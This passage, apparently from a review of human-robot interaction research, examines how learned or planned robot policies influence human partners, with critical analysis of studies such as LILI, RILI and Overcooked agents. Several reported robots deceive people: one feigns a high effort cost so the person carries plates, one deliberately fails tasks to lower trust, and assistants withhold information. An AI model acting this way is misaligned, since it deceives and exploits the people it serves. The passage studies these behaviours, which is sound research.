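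Even so, the robot earned the bonus for blocking on the left, not for influencing its opponent, and about a third of the shots would have gone there anyway. Sadigh and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded their highway car directly for slowing the human driver. The air hockey robot had to discover for itself that it could change its opponent's aim. The one-interaction version had the same bonus but did not shift the opponent's aim, so the bonus alone was not enough.

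The researchers' claim is correct as they phrase it, since no term in the reward refers to influence. But they had reason to expect the behaviour in air hockey, because they knew what influence would look like, built an opponent that could be influenced, and gave the robot a reason to influence it. The robot found only the method on its own. The point-mass task is better evidence for influence that nobody asked for, because its incentive came from the layout.

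An air hockey experiment without the bonus would help show whether some shots are easier to block than others. If they are, LILI should still shift the striker's aim towards them, by an amount that depends on how much easier they are. If all three shots are about equally hard to block, the shift should disappear.

### What a longer horizon adds

Xie and colleagues simulated two tasks in which the robot could do equally well whatever strategy the other agent used. In one, the robot had to land a spacecraft on one of two hidden targets. In the other, it had to drive a fast car past a slower one that might change lanes. With standard learning, the robot landed between the two targets and always moved to the left lane, even when the other car did too. The one-interaction version anticipated the correct target and took the lane the other car left free.

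In these tasks, the researchers report no difference between the one-interaction version and full LILI, which they attribute to every strategy being equally useful to the robot. This fits the reward-based account of influence. If the robot earns the same reward whatever its partner does next, it gains nothing by steering the partner, however far ahead it plans.

The driving task supports that account better than the landing task does. In the landing task, the target switched sides after every interaction whatever the robot did. No policy could have influenced it, so the absence of influence is not evidence about incentives. In the driving task, the other car tended to merge into the lane where the robot had last passed, so the robot did affect its behaviour but had no reason to prefer one lane to another.

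In air hockey and the point-mass task, by contrast, the partner reacts and some outcomes are worth more than others. In both tasks, the version that counted reward over a longer horizon shifted its partner's behaviour, while the version that counted reward over one interaction did not. The two versions differ only in this horizon, so the comparison is cleaner than most in this field. A designer who wanted the accurate predictions without the influence could have used the one-interaction version, which earned about 0.15 less reward per shot in air hockey.

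A longer horizon does not guarantee that the robot finds the influence that earns it the most reward. In *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) point out that a discounted sum effectively covers about the next 1/(1 − g) steps, or 10 steps when g is 0.9. They tested LILI in Bach or Stravinsky, a repeated game in which two players choose between two concerts. The players want to go together, but each prefers a different concert. LILI's partner was a simple Q-learning program whose starting estimates favoured its preferred concert, Stravinsky.

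The other player does best by continuing to choose Bach. It earns nothing while the partner keeps choosing Stravinsky, but eventually the partner's estimate for Stravinsky falls below its estimate for Bach, and from then on the player earns 2 every round. This is like the corridor standoff, with the partner's learning in place of the person's new habit. Kim and colleagues trained an agent to maximise its average reward over an unlimited future, and it consistently held out for Bach, because a finite standoff doesn't lower that average. LILI often gave in and settled for Stravinsky.

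Raising g did not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that LILI fell short of the best outcome at every value of g they tried, and its training became unstable as g approached 1. A horizon long enough to make influence worthwhile in theory can be too long for the robot to learn reliably.

A related difficulty arises when a robot must influence its partner before it can benefit. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, ran LILI in a task where a robot had to use messages from another agent, the speaker, to find a goal. The speaker kept the same code for the next interaction if the robot passed close to it, and otherwise switched to a new code at random. The detour was worthwhile in the long run because a robot can learn a code that stays the same, but it took the robot away from its goal and didn't help until the robot had learned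 to read the messages.

LILI discovered the detour at around interaction 1,250 but abandoned it because its task reward had fallen. A robot with an added reward for keeping the speaker's strategy unchanged learned the detour at around interaction 250 and kept making it. In another task from Wang and colleagues, LILI chased a target between two nearby positions when it could have held the target at a third, slightly further away. Wang and colleagues were arguing for the added reward and chose tasks that showed its advantage, but their results still limit what one can infer from the point-mass experiment. In that experiment, trapping the target brings a benefit in the very next interaction, so a learner that does it by chance has an immediate reason to continue. When the benefit of a behavior comes only after a long run of losses, ordinary training may never find that behavior, even if the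 best possible policy would include it.

### The human opponent

Xie and colleagues also meant to test LILI against people. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, the full policy worked well against another robot but was "too brittle" to generalise to human opponents. They used the one-interaction version instead, and it blocked 29 of 40 shots by one expert player. The robot trained by standard learning blocked 18 of 40.

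The difference is probably not due to chance (p is about 0.02 if each shot counts as independent), but results from one player cannot show how the robot would do against others. That player was also following the striker's rule of aiming away from the last block, and differed only in having imperfect aim. The result shows that the learned predictions can still work with some human imprecision. It does not show whether a robot can influence a person, because the robot in that test was not trained to influence its opponent and the person was not free to choose a strategy.

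It is uncertain why the full policy is brittle, but the robot's influence on its opponent may be the cause. A robot that keeps its striker alternating between left and middle sees fewer shots to the right during training. When a human misses the intended spot, the puck arrives somewhere the robot has rarely practiced defending, and the next shot no longer follows the robot's pattern. The one-interaction version trained on an even spread of shots, so it would suffer less. If this is right, a robot that successfully influences its training partners may become less able to cope with people who respond differently.

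*To Cooperate Better, Robots Need To Think About Hidden Agendas* (2020), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a different impression of the work. It was published after the work won the Best Paper award at that year's Conference on Robot Learning. The article describes LILI influencing the striker, then calls the results with a human shooter "similar but not quite as impressive". Sadigh, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to imperfections in the human's movements.

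The reported human test did not include the influencing policy, but a reader of the article would naturally assume that the same influencing robot had played the human and had influenced the human's aim a little less. The article also doesn't mention the bonus for blocking left, which makes the striker's shift in aim seem to come purely from the defender's skill. It says that the striking robot was soon "continually aiming" where the defender was most likely to block, but 59% of its shots still went somewhere other than the left.

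The researchers' own post is more open about the first two points, reporting both the bonus and the failure to generalise. Two years later, Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) wrote in *RILI* that LILI and the method of Wang and colleagues had shown promise between robots but had "not yet worked with humans". Their own method was meant to do so, and its successors have since been tested with people in games and shared tasks.

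## Helper robots that mislead people or withhold information

The robot cars and the air hockey arm influenced others mainly by where they moved. A robot that helps someone with a job can also influence them through what they infer about it from its actions. People rarely know exactly what a robot can do or how hard a task is for it, so they watch what it does and use that to decide how much to do themselves. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) showed that a robot maximising its own reward may do less than it could so that the person does more.

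### One plate instead of two

In the main example, a robot and a person set a table in two trips. Only one of them can carry plates on each trip, up to two at a time. At the end, each earns 1 point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. Whoever carries plates on a trip also loses points for the effort. This penalty is the square of the number of plates carried on that trip, multiplied by 0.2 for the robot or 0.25 for the person. The robot knows both multipliers, but the person knows only their own.

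The effort penalty is c times the square of the number of plates carried, so a second plate adds a larger penalty than the first. Bringing two plates on a trip is worth 2 − 4c, and bringing one is worth 1 − c. Two plates are best when c is below 1/3, one is best when c is between 1/3 and 1, and none is best when c is above 1.

At a cost of 0.2, a straightforward robot brings two plates on each trip. The table gets four plates, the robot earns 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the person earns 4 without doing anything.

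Suppose the robot brings only one plate on the first trip. A person who takes this at face value concludes that the robot's cost lies between 1/3 and 1, so carrying is hard for it. On the second trip, the person brings two plates and the robot brings none. The robot earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the person earns 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The robot gains 0.4, the person loses 2, and one fewer plate reaches the table.

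The robot's reward counts only plates and the robot's own effort, so this is emergent influence in the strict sense. A designer might add a small penalty for effort just to save the battery. If the reward also counted the person's effort, the same trick would score 3 − 0.2 − 1 = 1.8, and the robot would do better by carrying everything itself.

The person has only a weak reason to take over, though, because fetching two plates gains them 2 − 1 = 1, the same as they would gain by letting the robot fetch one more. Losey and Sadigh assume that the pair always settle on the same arrangement, and they list this as a limitation. If both stay put on the second trip, only one plate arrives and the robot earns 0.8. The trick therefore beats carrying everything only if the robot is more than 80% sure that the person will take over.

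### Four models of the person

Whether the robot tries this depends on its model of the person, the function *h* in the general form given earlier. Losey and Sadigh compare four:

- A *conservative* robot acts as if the person already knew its effort cost, so it has nothing to gain by pretending.
- An *optimistic* robot assumes that it can make the person believe in any cost it likes.
- A robot that models the person as *rational* assumes they learn from its actions while knowing that it may choose those actions to influence them.
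- A robot that models the person as *trusting* assumes they learn from its actions but take it to be a conservative robot.

The outcome also depends on the person's prior, their belief about the robot's cost before watching it. A person with the uniform prior considers every cost from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, while one with the confident prior considers low costs much more likely than high ones.

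| Model of the person | Prior | Robot brings | Person brings | Person's estimate of robot's cost | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | None needed | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 0.2 (correct) | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | None needed | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | Above 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational | Uniform | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 0.57 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting | Uniform | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 0.67 | 2.8 | 2 |
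| Rational | Confident | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 0.22 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting | Confident | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 0.43 | 2.8 | 2 |

A rational person can work out which robots would bluff. Bluffing earns a robot 3 − c and carrying everything earns it 4 − 8c, so bluffing earns more whenever c is above 1/7. From a single plate, a rational person can therefore infer only that the cost is between 1/7 and 1. Under the uniform prior, the average over that range is 4/7, which is above 1/3, so the person carries the plates anyway. Losey and Sadigh's own results show that being rational is not enough to make a person reluctant to carry, although they write at one point that a rational person always is.

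Under the confident prior, most of the probability between 1/7 and 1 is close to 1/7, so the rational person's estimate stays below 1/3 and they leave the plates to the robot. The robot can predict this, so it carries all four.

The same prior does not help a trusting person. They believe that no robot with a cost below 1/3 would bring just one plate, so when they see one plate, they rule out every cost below 1/3. Their estimate is therefore at least 1/3, whatever prior they started with.

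### Pushing a table the wrong way

Losey and Sadigh next simulated a robot and a person pushing a table to a goal within ten seconds. Each was penalized for the table's final error and for its own pushing. The simulated person initially believed the robot's penalty for pushing was about 0.1, when it was about 5. After each push, the person adjusted that estimate to reduce the difference between the push they had expected from the robot and the one they saw.

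The conservative and optimistic robots always pushed the table towards the goal. The robot that modelled the person as trusting began by pushing it away from the goal. The person concluded that the robot gave high priority to saving effort, and took over. The robot used more effort in total than the other two but ended with a lower cost, because the table finished closer to the goal. The person's cost was also lower.

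Both sides gained because the person had started out expecting the robot to do pushing that it was never going to do, a mistake that hurt them both. The robot's push in the wrong direction corrected that mistake by raising the person's estimate from 0.1 towards 5. In the plate example, by contrast, the trusting person with a uniform prior ended up believing the cost was more than three times its true value. In both cases the robot gave up some reward at the start to change the person's estimate, and whether the person benefited depended on what they had believed before.

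The method can also fail. When Losey and Sadigh simulated people who never updated their estimate, the wrong-way push wasted effort and could leave the robot worse off than the simpler robots. They advise that a robot unsure how fast its partner learns should assume a fast learner, because it then plans fewer of these pushes.

### The pendulum study

Ten volunteers then used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a moving cart, sharing control with a virtual robot. Each did five trials with a conservative robot, which always pushed to keep the pendulum upright, and five with a robot that began by pushing it over.

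With the second robot, people were at the controls for more of the time (t(9) = 4.8, p < .001) and the pendulum was upright for less of it (t(9) = 3.1, p < .05). They also agreed less that the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright, with an average rating of 3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for the conservative robot. They felt they understood both robots about equally well.

This is weak evidence that robots learn to mislead people. Losey and Sadigh wrote the misleading behaviour by hand, as a rule inspired by their theory, so no optimiser found it. They also treated the robot as having a reward for user involvement, so the designers asked for the influence. They had a reason to want users involved, since robots that help people recover movement after a stroke can help too much, and patients then stop trying.

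People might have worked harder because the pushes knocked over the pendulum they were balancing, rather than because their beliefs had changed. A comparison with the same pushes presented as gusts of wind would separate the two explanations.

Losey and Sadigh say that participants wrongly thought the robot did not want the pendulum upright. But half of that survey measure asked whether the robot's objective differed from the participant's, and participants who thought so were right when the robot was rewarded for user involvement.

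### Failing on purpose

In the plate example, the robot and the person have different rewards. Sharing one reward would remove that incentive to mislead, but not every incentive to give a false impression. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave a robot arm and a person a single team reward for clearing three bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could take over or let it continue.

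| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot drops it | Person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The robot planned with a model of how much the person trusted it. The researchers had fitted the model to data from 222 people, whose trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. When the robot was reliable, its best plan was to move the bottles first, which truthfully showed the person that it was reliable, and leave the glass until the person trusted it more. It earned more reward than a robot that ignored trust and started with the glass, both with 201 people online (p = .006) and with 20 in person (p = .004). People also took the glass away from it 31% less often online and 71% less often in person.

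Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot with a 90% chance of dropping the glass. Letting the robot try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, so the team does much better if the person takes over. The robot first reached for the can to see whether the person would step in. If the person did not, the robot inferred that they trusted it too much and deliberately failed with the bottles. By the time it reached for the glass, the person trusted it less and was likely to take over.

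The person correctly comes to believe that this robot should not handle the glass, but the evidence is fake, because the robot could have managed the bottles. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36, compared with −1.65 for one designed to maximise trust (p < .001).

The designers made the trick possible by adding deliberate failure to the robot's list of actions. They also cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3, so the robot loses at most 0.9 by dropping all three. That loss is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. With the original reward, the threshold would have been 38 points. The paper's abstract mentions the deliberate failures directly after the experiments with people, but no person ever encountered the robot that failed on purpose. Those experiments used only a robot that always succeeded.

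A robot may also lower a person's trust for a reason unrelated to its abilities. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) simulated a robot whose model of the person included reverse psychology, the habit of doing the opposite of what the robot suggests. The robot deliberately reduced the person's trust to exploit this habit, since someone who reliably does the opposite is as easy to steer as someone who obeys.

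Chen and colleagues point out that their arm could not speak. If it could have said "I will probably drop the glass", it would not have needed to drop the bottles. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove a similar general result for a closely related behaviour, hiding information. They study a software assistant that has the same reward as the person it helps. In one of their examples, the person picks a version of a program from a list. The assistant knows which versions will work on the person's computer but cannot tell the person, so its best policy is to delete the versions that won't work.

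If the assistant can send messages freely, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which it hides nothing and the person takes what they see at face value. But Emmons and colleagues warn that real messages take time and that people may misunderstand them, so they expect the incentive to hide information to matter in practice even for assistants that can send text.

Emmons and colleagues also found an incentive to withhold information that does not depend on the assistant having private information. Suppose one of two options is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary names the better option, and a long manual also gives its exact value. In their model, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(expected value), so mistakes are more likely when the options are close in value. With only the summary, the person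 expects the better option to be worth 4 and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, the person earns 3.86 on average, because they choose wrongly 27% of the time when the better option is worth only 1. The assistant therefore does better by withholding the manual. The gain is small and depends on this model of human error, which they did not test on people.

### Hiding abilities under a shared reward

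Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner that chooses between revealing the robot's capabilities to a person and getting on with the task by taking the best action given what the person currently knows. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, asked when a robot's best policy is to reveal nothing.

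In their motivating example, a person and a robot arm build a tower and both want it tall and stable. A *capable* robot can reach any block, while a *confused* one can reach only the small blocks near it. The person should add large blocks alongside a capable robot and small ones alongside a confused one, but does not know which kind they have. Under some conditions, the team's expected reward is higher if both kinds of robot build the small tower, even though one would expect a capable robot to start with a large block to show what it can do. Sagheb and colleagues call a robot *opaque* if the person ends up with the same belief about it whichever kind it is.

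Their method treats the person's belief b as part of the situation, alongside the physical state s:

V(s, b) = r(s) + max over actions of Σ b(θ) × V(next state, next belief)

Here V is the total reward from that point on, r is the reward that both sides share, and θ is the kind of robot. The sum weights each kind by how likely the person thinks it is. The reward includes no bonus for informing the person. A revealing action increases the total reward only if the person's later choices then gain more reward than the robot gives up by taking the action.

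The proof is a worked example on a line from 0 to 2. The team earns 1 for finishing at a near block at 0, 2 for finishing at a far block at 2, and nothing elsewhere. It starts at 0.6 and has five moves. On each move, the person can shift the team's position by 0.2 either way or stay still. A capable robot shifts it by 0.1 either way, and a confused robot can only shift it 0.1 towards the near block. The person thinks there is a 20% chance the robot is capable.

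If a capable robot and a person both head for the far block from the start, they will barely reach it, since five moves of 0.3 cover 1.5 and the block is 1.4 away. Yet the optimal policy sends both kinds of robot to the near block whatever the person does, so the person never finds out which kind they had.

The result depends on the person learning slowly. Suppose the person and a capable robot both start towards the far block, and this raises the person's estimate that the robot is capable from 20% to only 30%. The person now values carrying on at 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, because after another move that way with a confused robot it would be too late to get back to the near block. Turning round is worth a certain 1, so the person turns round, and the capable robot gains nothing from having shown its ability. A person who could recognise a capable robot from a single move would carry on to the far block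 with it, and would still have time to turn back with a confused one. That policy is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, compared with 1 for going straight to the near block.

Sagheb and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of the line task and a robot-arm task, which they solved from many starting points. Opaque behaviour was optimal from more of these points when there were fewer moves or when the simulated person learned more slowly. With very few moves, it was sometimes optimal even when the simulated person was an ideal learner.

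Whether hiding an ability counts as influence is debatable, since the person acts as they would have without any evidence about the robot's ability. But an opaque robot does lead the person to act differently than they would if it revealed its ability, and it gets no reward for secrecy itself.

### What people did with opaque robots

Sagheb and colleagues tested 43 people. Thirty shared control of a simulated car online, in tasks of three moves each, and 13 built towers with a real robot arm. Everyone worked with both an opaque robot and a transparent one, whose reward included a bonus for actions that revealed its type.

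Teams earned more with the opaque robot, both online (t(179) = 2.62, p < .05) and in person (p < .001). In-person participants correctly identified the transparent robot's type 75% of the time and the opaque robot's type 48% of the time, no better than guessing. They did not clearly prefer either robot.

The scoring in the tower task heavily favoured the opaque robot. In each round, a pair scored 0.7 for two tall blocks, 0.5 for two short ones and -0.4 for one of each. Compared with agreeing on short blocks, agreeing on tall ones gained a pair only 0.2, while a mismatch lost them 0.9. Participants identified the robot's type correctly only 75% of the time, even when it was trying to reveal it. If tall blocks had been worth more, or the towers had been taller, the transparent robot might have outperformed the opaque one.

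Because of its bonus, the transparent robot was also maximising something other than the team's score, so in theory it could not beat an optimal robot. The studies add the finding that real people responded to the opaque robot roughly as the theory assumes. The likely reason, according to Sagheb and colleagues, is that the opaque robot chose the same block whatever its type, so people could easily predict its next move even though they could not tell what it was capable of.

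### When being easy to read pays

*When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) found that a robot often does better by giving up some reward in theory to be easier to predict, which seems at first to contradict the previous result. The paper studied repeated Stackelberg games in which the robot moves according to fixed probabilities and the other side estimates those probabilities by counting the robot's past actions.

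Their example is a car that meets the same pedestrian repeatedly. In each cell, the car's reward comes first.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Car proceeds | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

If the car stops with probability p, waiting is worth 2p to the pedestrian and crossing is worth 1, so the pedestrian waits when p is above 0.5. If the pedestrian knows p, the car should therefore stop just over half the time. The pedestrian then always waits, and the car's average reward is about 0.5 × 2 = 1 per meeting.

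A pedestrian who has met the car once knows only what it did that time. If it proceeded, which happens about half the time, they expect it to proceed again and cross. The car's average reward at the second meeting is then about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5. A car that always stops earns 0, which is worse than 1 in theory but better than −1.5.

Karabag and colleagues call the shortfall, here 2.5, the *inferability gap*. They prove that after k meetings it is at most proportional to

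√(2p(1 − p)) / √k

for a robot with two actions. The gap vanishes when the robot always does the same thing, and halving the bound takes four times as many meetings. The bound is also looser when p is close to the point where the pedestrian's best choice changes, which is exactly where the theoretically best car sits.

They also ran a study in which 24 people drove up to a simulated junction and met cars that each had one of six probabilities of stopping. Each person met two of these cars, 15 times each. The car that stopped 60% of the time should have had a higher average reward than those that stopped 75% or 90% of the time, but its average was lower than both and below zero. Only about eight people met each car, so the study is more useful as an illustration than as a precise measurement.

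Short interactions favour opaque robots in one body of work and readable robots in the other, but the person has to work out different things in each. The pedestrian needs to predict what the car will do, and a wrong prediction gives the car a penalty of 8. The tower builder would like to know what the robot is able to do, but can manage without knowing as long as its next move is predictable. A robot that always picks the small block is perfectly readable by the measure Karabag and colleagues use. In both cases, the robot does well by acting consistently when there is little time to learn.

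The size of the gap also depends on how far the two sides' interests align. Karabag and colleagues show that the robot can keep the gap small when the game is almost purely cooperative, because it can commit to the action that suits both sides. It can also do so when the game is almost purely competitive, because the other side's mistakes then help the robot. The drone that kept people unsure whether it would give way benefited from such mistakes, as did the cars in the junction study that stopped less than half the time. Those cars did better than they would have if drivers had known their true probabilities of stopping, partly because drivers misjudged them and stopped unnecessarily.

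## Learned influence tested on people in shared tasks

In most of the human studies described so far, engineers supplied either the influential behaviour or a model of how people react. The air hockey arm learned from experience, but only its non-influencing version played against a person. Parekh and Losey later let an agent learn by playing against people, and a group at UC Berkeley trained one on recordings of people cooking together in a video game.

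Both agents scored higher than the alternatives, but as in air hockey, good prediction can raise a score even if people don't change what they do.

### Playing tag

LILI assumes that everyone reacts to the robot in the same way. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey replaced it with RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent), which also tries to work out how the current partner reacts. Like LILI, it learns only from the robot's own record of play:

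1. An encoder, trained with a decoder much as in LILI, turns the record of a finished round into z, which here describes the person's strategy in that same round.
2. Another encoder reads the z values from the last several rounds and produces p, a description of how this person changes strategy.
3. A predictor combines p with the latest z and the record of the latest round. It forecasts the next z and how uncertain that forecast is.
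4. The policy chooses actions from the robot's position, the forecast z, p and the uncertainty.

Suppose two people both hid at the top of a circle in the last round, and the robot finished in the same place with each of them. One has been moving a quarter-turn clockwise every round, while the other moves away from wherever the robot finished. LILI uses only a single round, so it makes the same forecast for both people. RILI also uses earlier rounds, so it can distinguish between them. Like LILI's reward, RILI's has no term for influence.

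Parekh and Losey tested RILI on 22 people in the circle task that LILI had learned, with a person in place of the scripted target. The person clicked on a hiding place on a circle of radius 1, and the robot had ten steps to reach it without seeing it. The robot again started nearer the top, and its reward at each step was the negative of its distance from the hiding place. The person saw only where the robot finished. RILI and LILI each started with no training and played 15,000 rounds, keeping what they had learned from one participant to the next.

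RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI did (p < .001), where a catch meant finishing within 0.5 of the person. Better prediction alone could explain that gain.

Parekh and Losey looked for influence by counting how often people hid in the upper half of the circle, which the robot could reach sooner. Someone choosing at random would hide there about half the time. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often against RILI than against LILI (Z = −6.16, p < .001). This is the most direct evidence in these studies that an agent with a plain task reward learned to influence people. The change also went against the participants' interests, since they were trying to get away.

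The result rests on very few people. The 22 participants shared 15,000 rounds against each method, or about 680 each. If they all played a similar number, the last 1,000 rounds came from the last two participants, so the p-value is mostly evidence that those two people hid in different places against the two opponents. Parekh and Losey also let people move at most a quarter of the way round the circle each time, because in early trials everyone ran to the opposite side. People who could move freely might be harder to steer, or easier if they all react alike.

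RILI and LILI both maximise long-run reward, so comparing them does not show that the long horizon produced the shift. Testing a version of RILI trained to maximise only each round's reward would help. If people hid in the upper half just as often against that version, the shift would be a side effect of how the robot chases people, rather than something training selected because it increased later reward.

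### Matching towers

The second RILI study used a real robot arm and tested prediction more than influence. In each round, a participant chose one of five coloured blocks for a tower, and the arm then tried to pick the same colour without seeing the choice. Parekh and Losey had trained the arm beforehand over 10,000 rounds with simulated partners who avoided the arm's last block, copied it or ignored it. Eleven people then played 30 rounds with each method, and ten got more matches with RILI than with LILI (p < .001 overall).

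The arm's reward was the negative of its distance from the person's block, plus a bonus when the person chose the block on their far right, which was the easiest for the arm to reach. The designers were therefore rewarding a particular human choice, so a shift towards that block would not have been emergent. People showed little sign of a shift anyway, as those working with RILI chose one of the two end blocks 41% of the time, compared with 40% expected by chance. Parekh and Losey had also asked people to settle on a pattern and keep to it, which made it harder for the robot to change their behaviour.

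LILI may have influenced people more than RILI did. It reached for the middle block 86.7% of the time, which, like going to the centre of the circle, is a safe choice for a robot that cannot predict which block the person will pick. People chose the middle block 33.6% of the time with LILI and 22% with RILI. Two participants copied whatever the robot had picked last, so they tended to follow LILI to the middle, and LILI got its best results with them. These two could account for the whole difference, because if both had picked the middle block every time instead of one time in five, they would have added 48 middle choices out of 330, or about 15 percentage points.

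LILI gained from changing those two people's choices, so this counts as influence. But RILI matched the same two people even more often, so good prediction helped more than influence in this task.

### A strategy that nobody in the recordings used

Fifteen thousand rounds is a lot to ask of people, and in a task riskier than tag, an untrained robot could hurt someone. *Offline reinforcement learning* avoids both problems by learning from a fixed record of past behaviour, with no new trials. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) applied it to a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks earn points by filling pots with onions or tomatoes, plating the soup and delivering it.

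The agent estimates the long-run value of each action by Q-learning, as in the corridor example, so it can combine parts of different recorded games rather than just copy the players.

In an example with invented numbers, a player in one recording picks up a plate by mistake, puts it on the counter and earns nothing afterwards. In another, a player picks up a plate that was lying beside them and delivers a soup worth 10 points two steps later. With g at 0.9, the agent learns that having a plate beside its partner is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Putting a plate there is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 8.1, or about 7.3, even though the player who did it earned nothing. The agent can now leave plates for its partner on purpose, which nobody in the recordings did.

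This works only if the agent's neural network treats the two situations as alike. Hong and colleagues described each moment with 64 numbers, including the positions of the other player and the nearest plate, so a plate beside a partner is described in much the same way in any game. They also used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates for actions that the recorded players did not take in similar situations. The agent can't try those actions during training, so it couldn't correct an estimate that was too high.

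The agent can still draw wrong conclusions about cause and effect from the recordings. The player who picked up the nearby plate may have been about to serve the soup anyway. The agent would then attribute to the plate an effect it didn't have, and only a test with people would show the mistake.

Hong and colleagues recorded 20 ordinary games between people, plus five in which one player secretly earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters. They then recalculated the rewards in the recordings under new scoring rules. A soup counted double in one kitchen if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes.

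Ten people played with the trained agents, for a total of 30 games of 400 steps with each method in each kitchen. The alternatives to the offline agent were two agents that imitated the recordings and one that had practised with other programs. Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game* reports that teams with the offline agent averaged 220 points when human deliveries counted double, about 50% more than with the best alternative. With the tomato bonus they averaged 165, about twice as many as with the best alternative.

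The evidence that people changed their behaviour is weaker, because it is a single example from one game. The agent put a plate near the person and went to fetch more ingredients. The person then dropped the onion they were carrying and plated the soup. Hong and colleagues found no such handover in the recordings, so the agent seems to have put the strategy together itself.

They also found that teams earned far more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, and took this as a sign that coordination was improving. But a game starts with no soup cooking, so almost any team would earn more at the end. Stefanos Nikolaidis, who worked on the trust studies described earlier but not on this one, told Science News that he wished the researchers had better documented the behaviour in the recordings and how people's behaviour changed. A count of the soups that people delivered with each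 agent would have addressed much of this.

The designers requested influence through the delivery bonus, which rewards something the person does. The tomato bonus rewards only the soup's ingredients, so steering a person away from onions is a by-product. Even so, Hong and colleagues chose tasks in which the agent needed its partner to behave differently.

### Blocking the way to the onions

An agent that reacts only to the current scene cannot detect when its partner changes plans. Hong and colleagues therefore trained another version that tracks the partner's latent strategy as it changes during a game. An encoder converts the last four moments of play into eight numbers, which the policy takes as an extra input. The encoder learns by using these numbers to predict the partner's next action.

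Tomato soups again counted double, this time in kitchens where the cooks could get in each other's way. The agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions, but only while it inferred that the partner was heading for them. When the partner turned to the tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work. Inferring the partner's strategy raised scores by about 50% on average, according to Science News.

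This strategy may be less original than leaving a plate, because the agent may well have seen people blocking in the recorded games. In the 20 games recorded for each of these kitchens, only one player knew about the tomato bonus. Hong and colleagues set the games up this way so that the informed player would try to influence the other.

In another test, each agent worked with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, and all the agents scored about the same. The strategy-tracking agent's higher scores with people therefore depend on how people behave, not simply on better cooking. The agent could have earned those scores by predicting people's changes of plan or by causing them. The scripted partner never changes plan, so the agent could do neither in this test. A partner that switched between onions and tomatoes on a fixed timetable would separate the two explanations, because an agent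 could predict those switches but not cause them.

Hong and colleagues call this long-term influence, but their games were short. Their 400 steps would last 40 seconds at the game speed used in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), another Overcooked study. Its own games lasted four minutes, partly to compare how well agents adapt to a team during play. Someone could give up on the onions within 40 seconds, but a game that short can't show that they would avoid onions in the next one.

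Task reward alone does not always produce this kind of teamwork. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) found that a standard learning method struggled to discover a simple assembly line in a three-player Overcooked kitchen. They made influence part of the training objective by adding a reward for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up with a useful move, and another for steering the team towards patterns of play that had scored well. Their agent improved team performance, including in a study of 30 people who played in teams of two humans and one agent.

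### Getting people to reveal their goals

Ghose and colleagues built a planner that influences people by design. It steers them towards *critical decision points*, where their next move reveals the most about their goal. To find these points, the planner predicts a person's actions under each possible goal and adds up the differences between each pair of predictions.

Suppose a robot cook has inferred that a person is making either a parfait or oatmeal. Both need a spoon, but only the parfait needs sugar and only the oatmeal needs salt. If the robot fetches the spoon, the person is more likely to fetch the sugar or salt next, and the robot can then tell which dish it is. The robot's planner prefers steps that many recipes share, partly because they are unlikely to be wasted and partly because they leave the person to take the steps that reveal the recipe. In the cooking task, the planner's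 objective weights gaining information ten times as heavily as taking useful actions.

In tests with simulated people and 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps, this robot and its partner needed 0.70 extra steps, compared with 7.02 to 11.0 for three other methods. The improvement comes from the robot making fewer mistakes. The person still cooks the same dish, and only the order of their steps changes.

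The competitive version is a game of hide-and-seek between two wheeled robots, one of them controlled by a person. The seeker shows itself so that the hider flees, then moves out of sight. The hider returns to its planned route and reveals where it is going when it reaches a point where the possible routes separate. In 30 physical trials, the seeker caught the hider in 27 steps on average. A seeker that explored at random took 39 more steps, and one that only chased the hider took 24 more.

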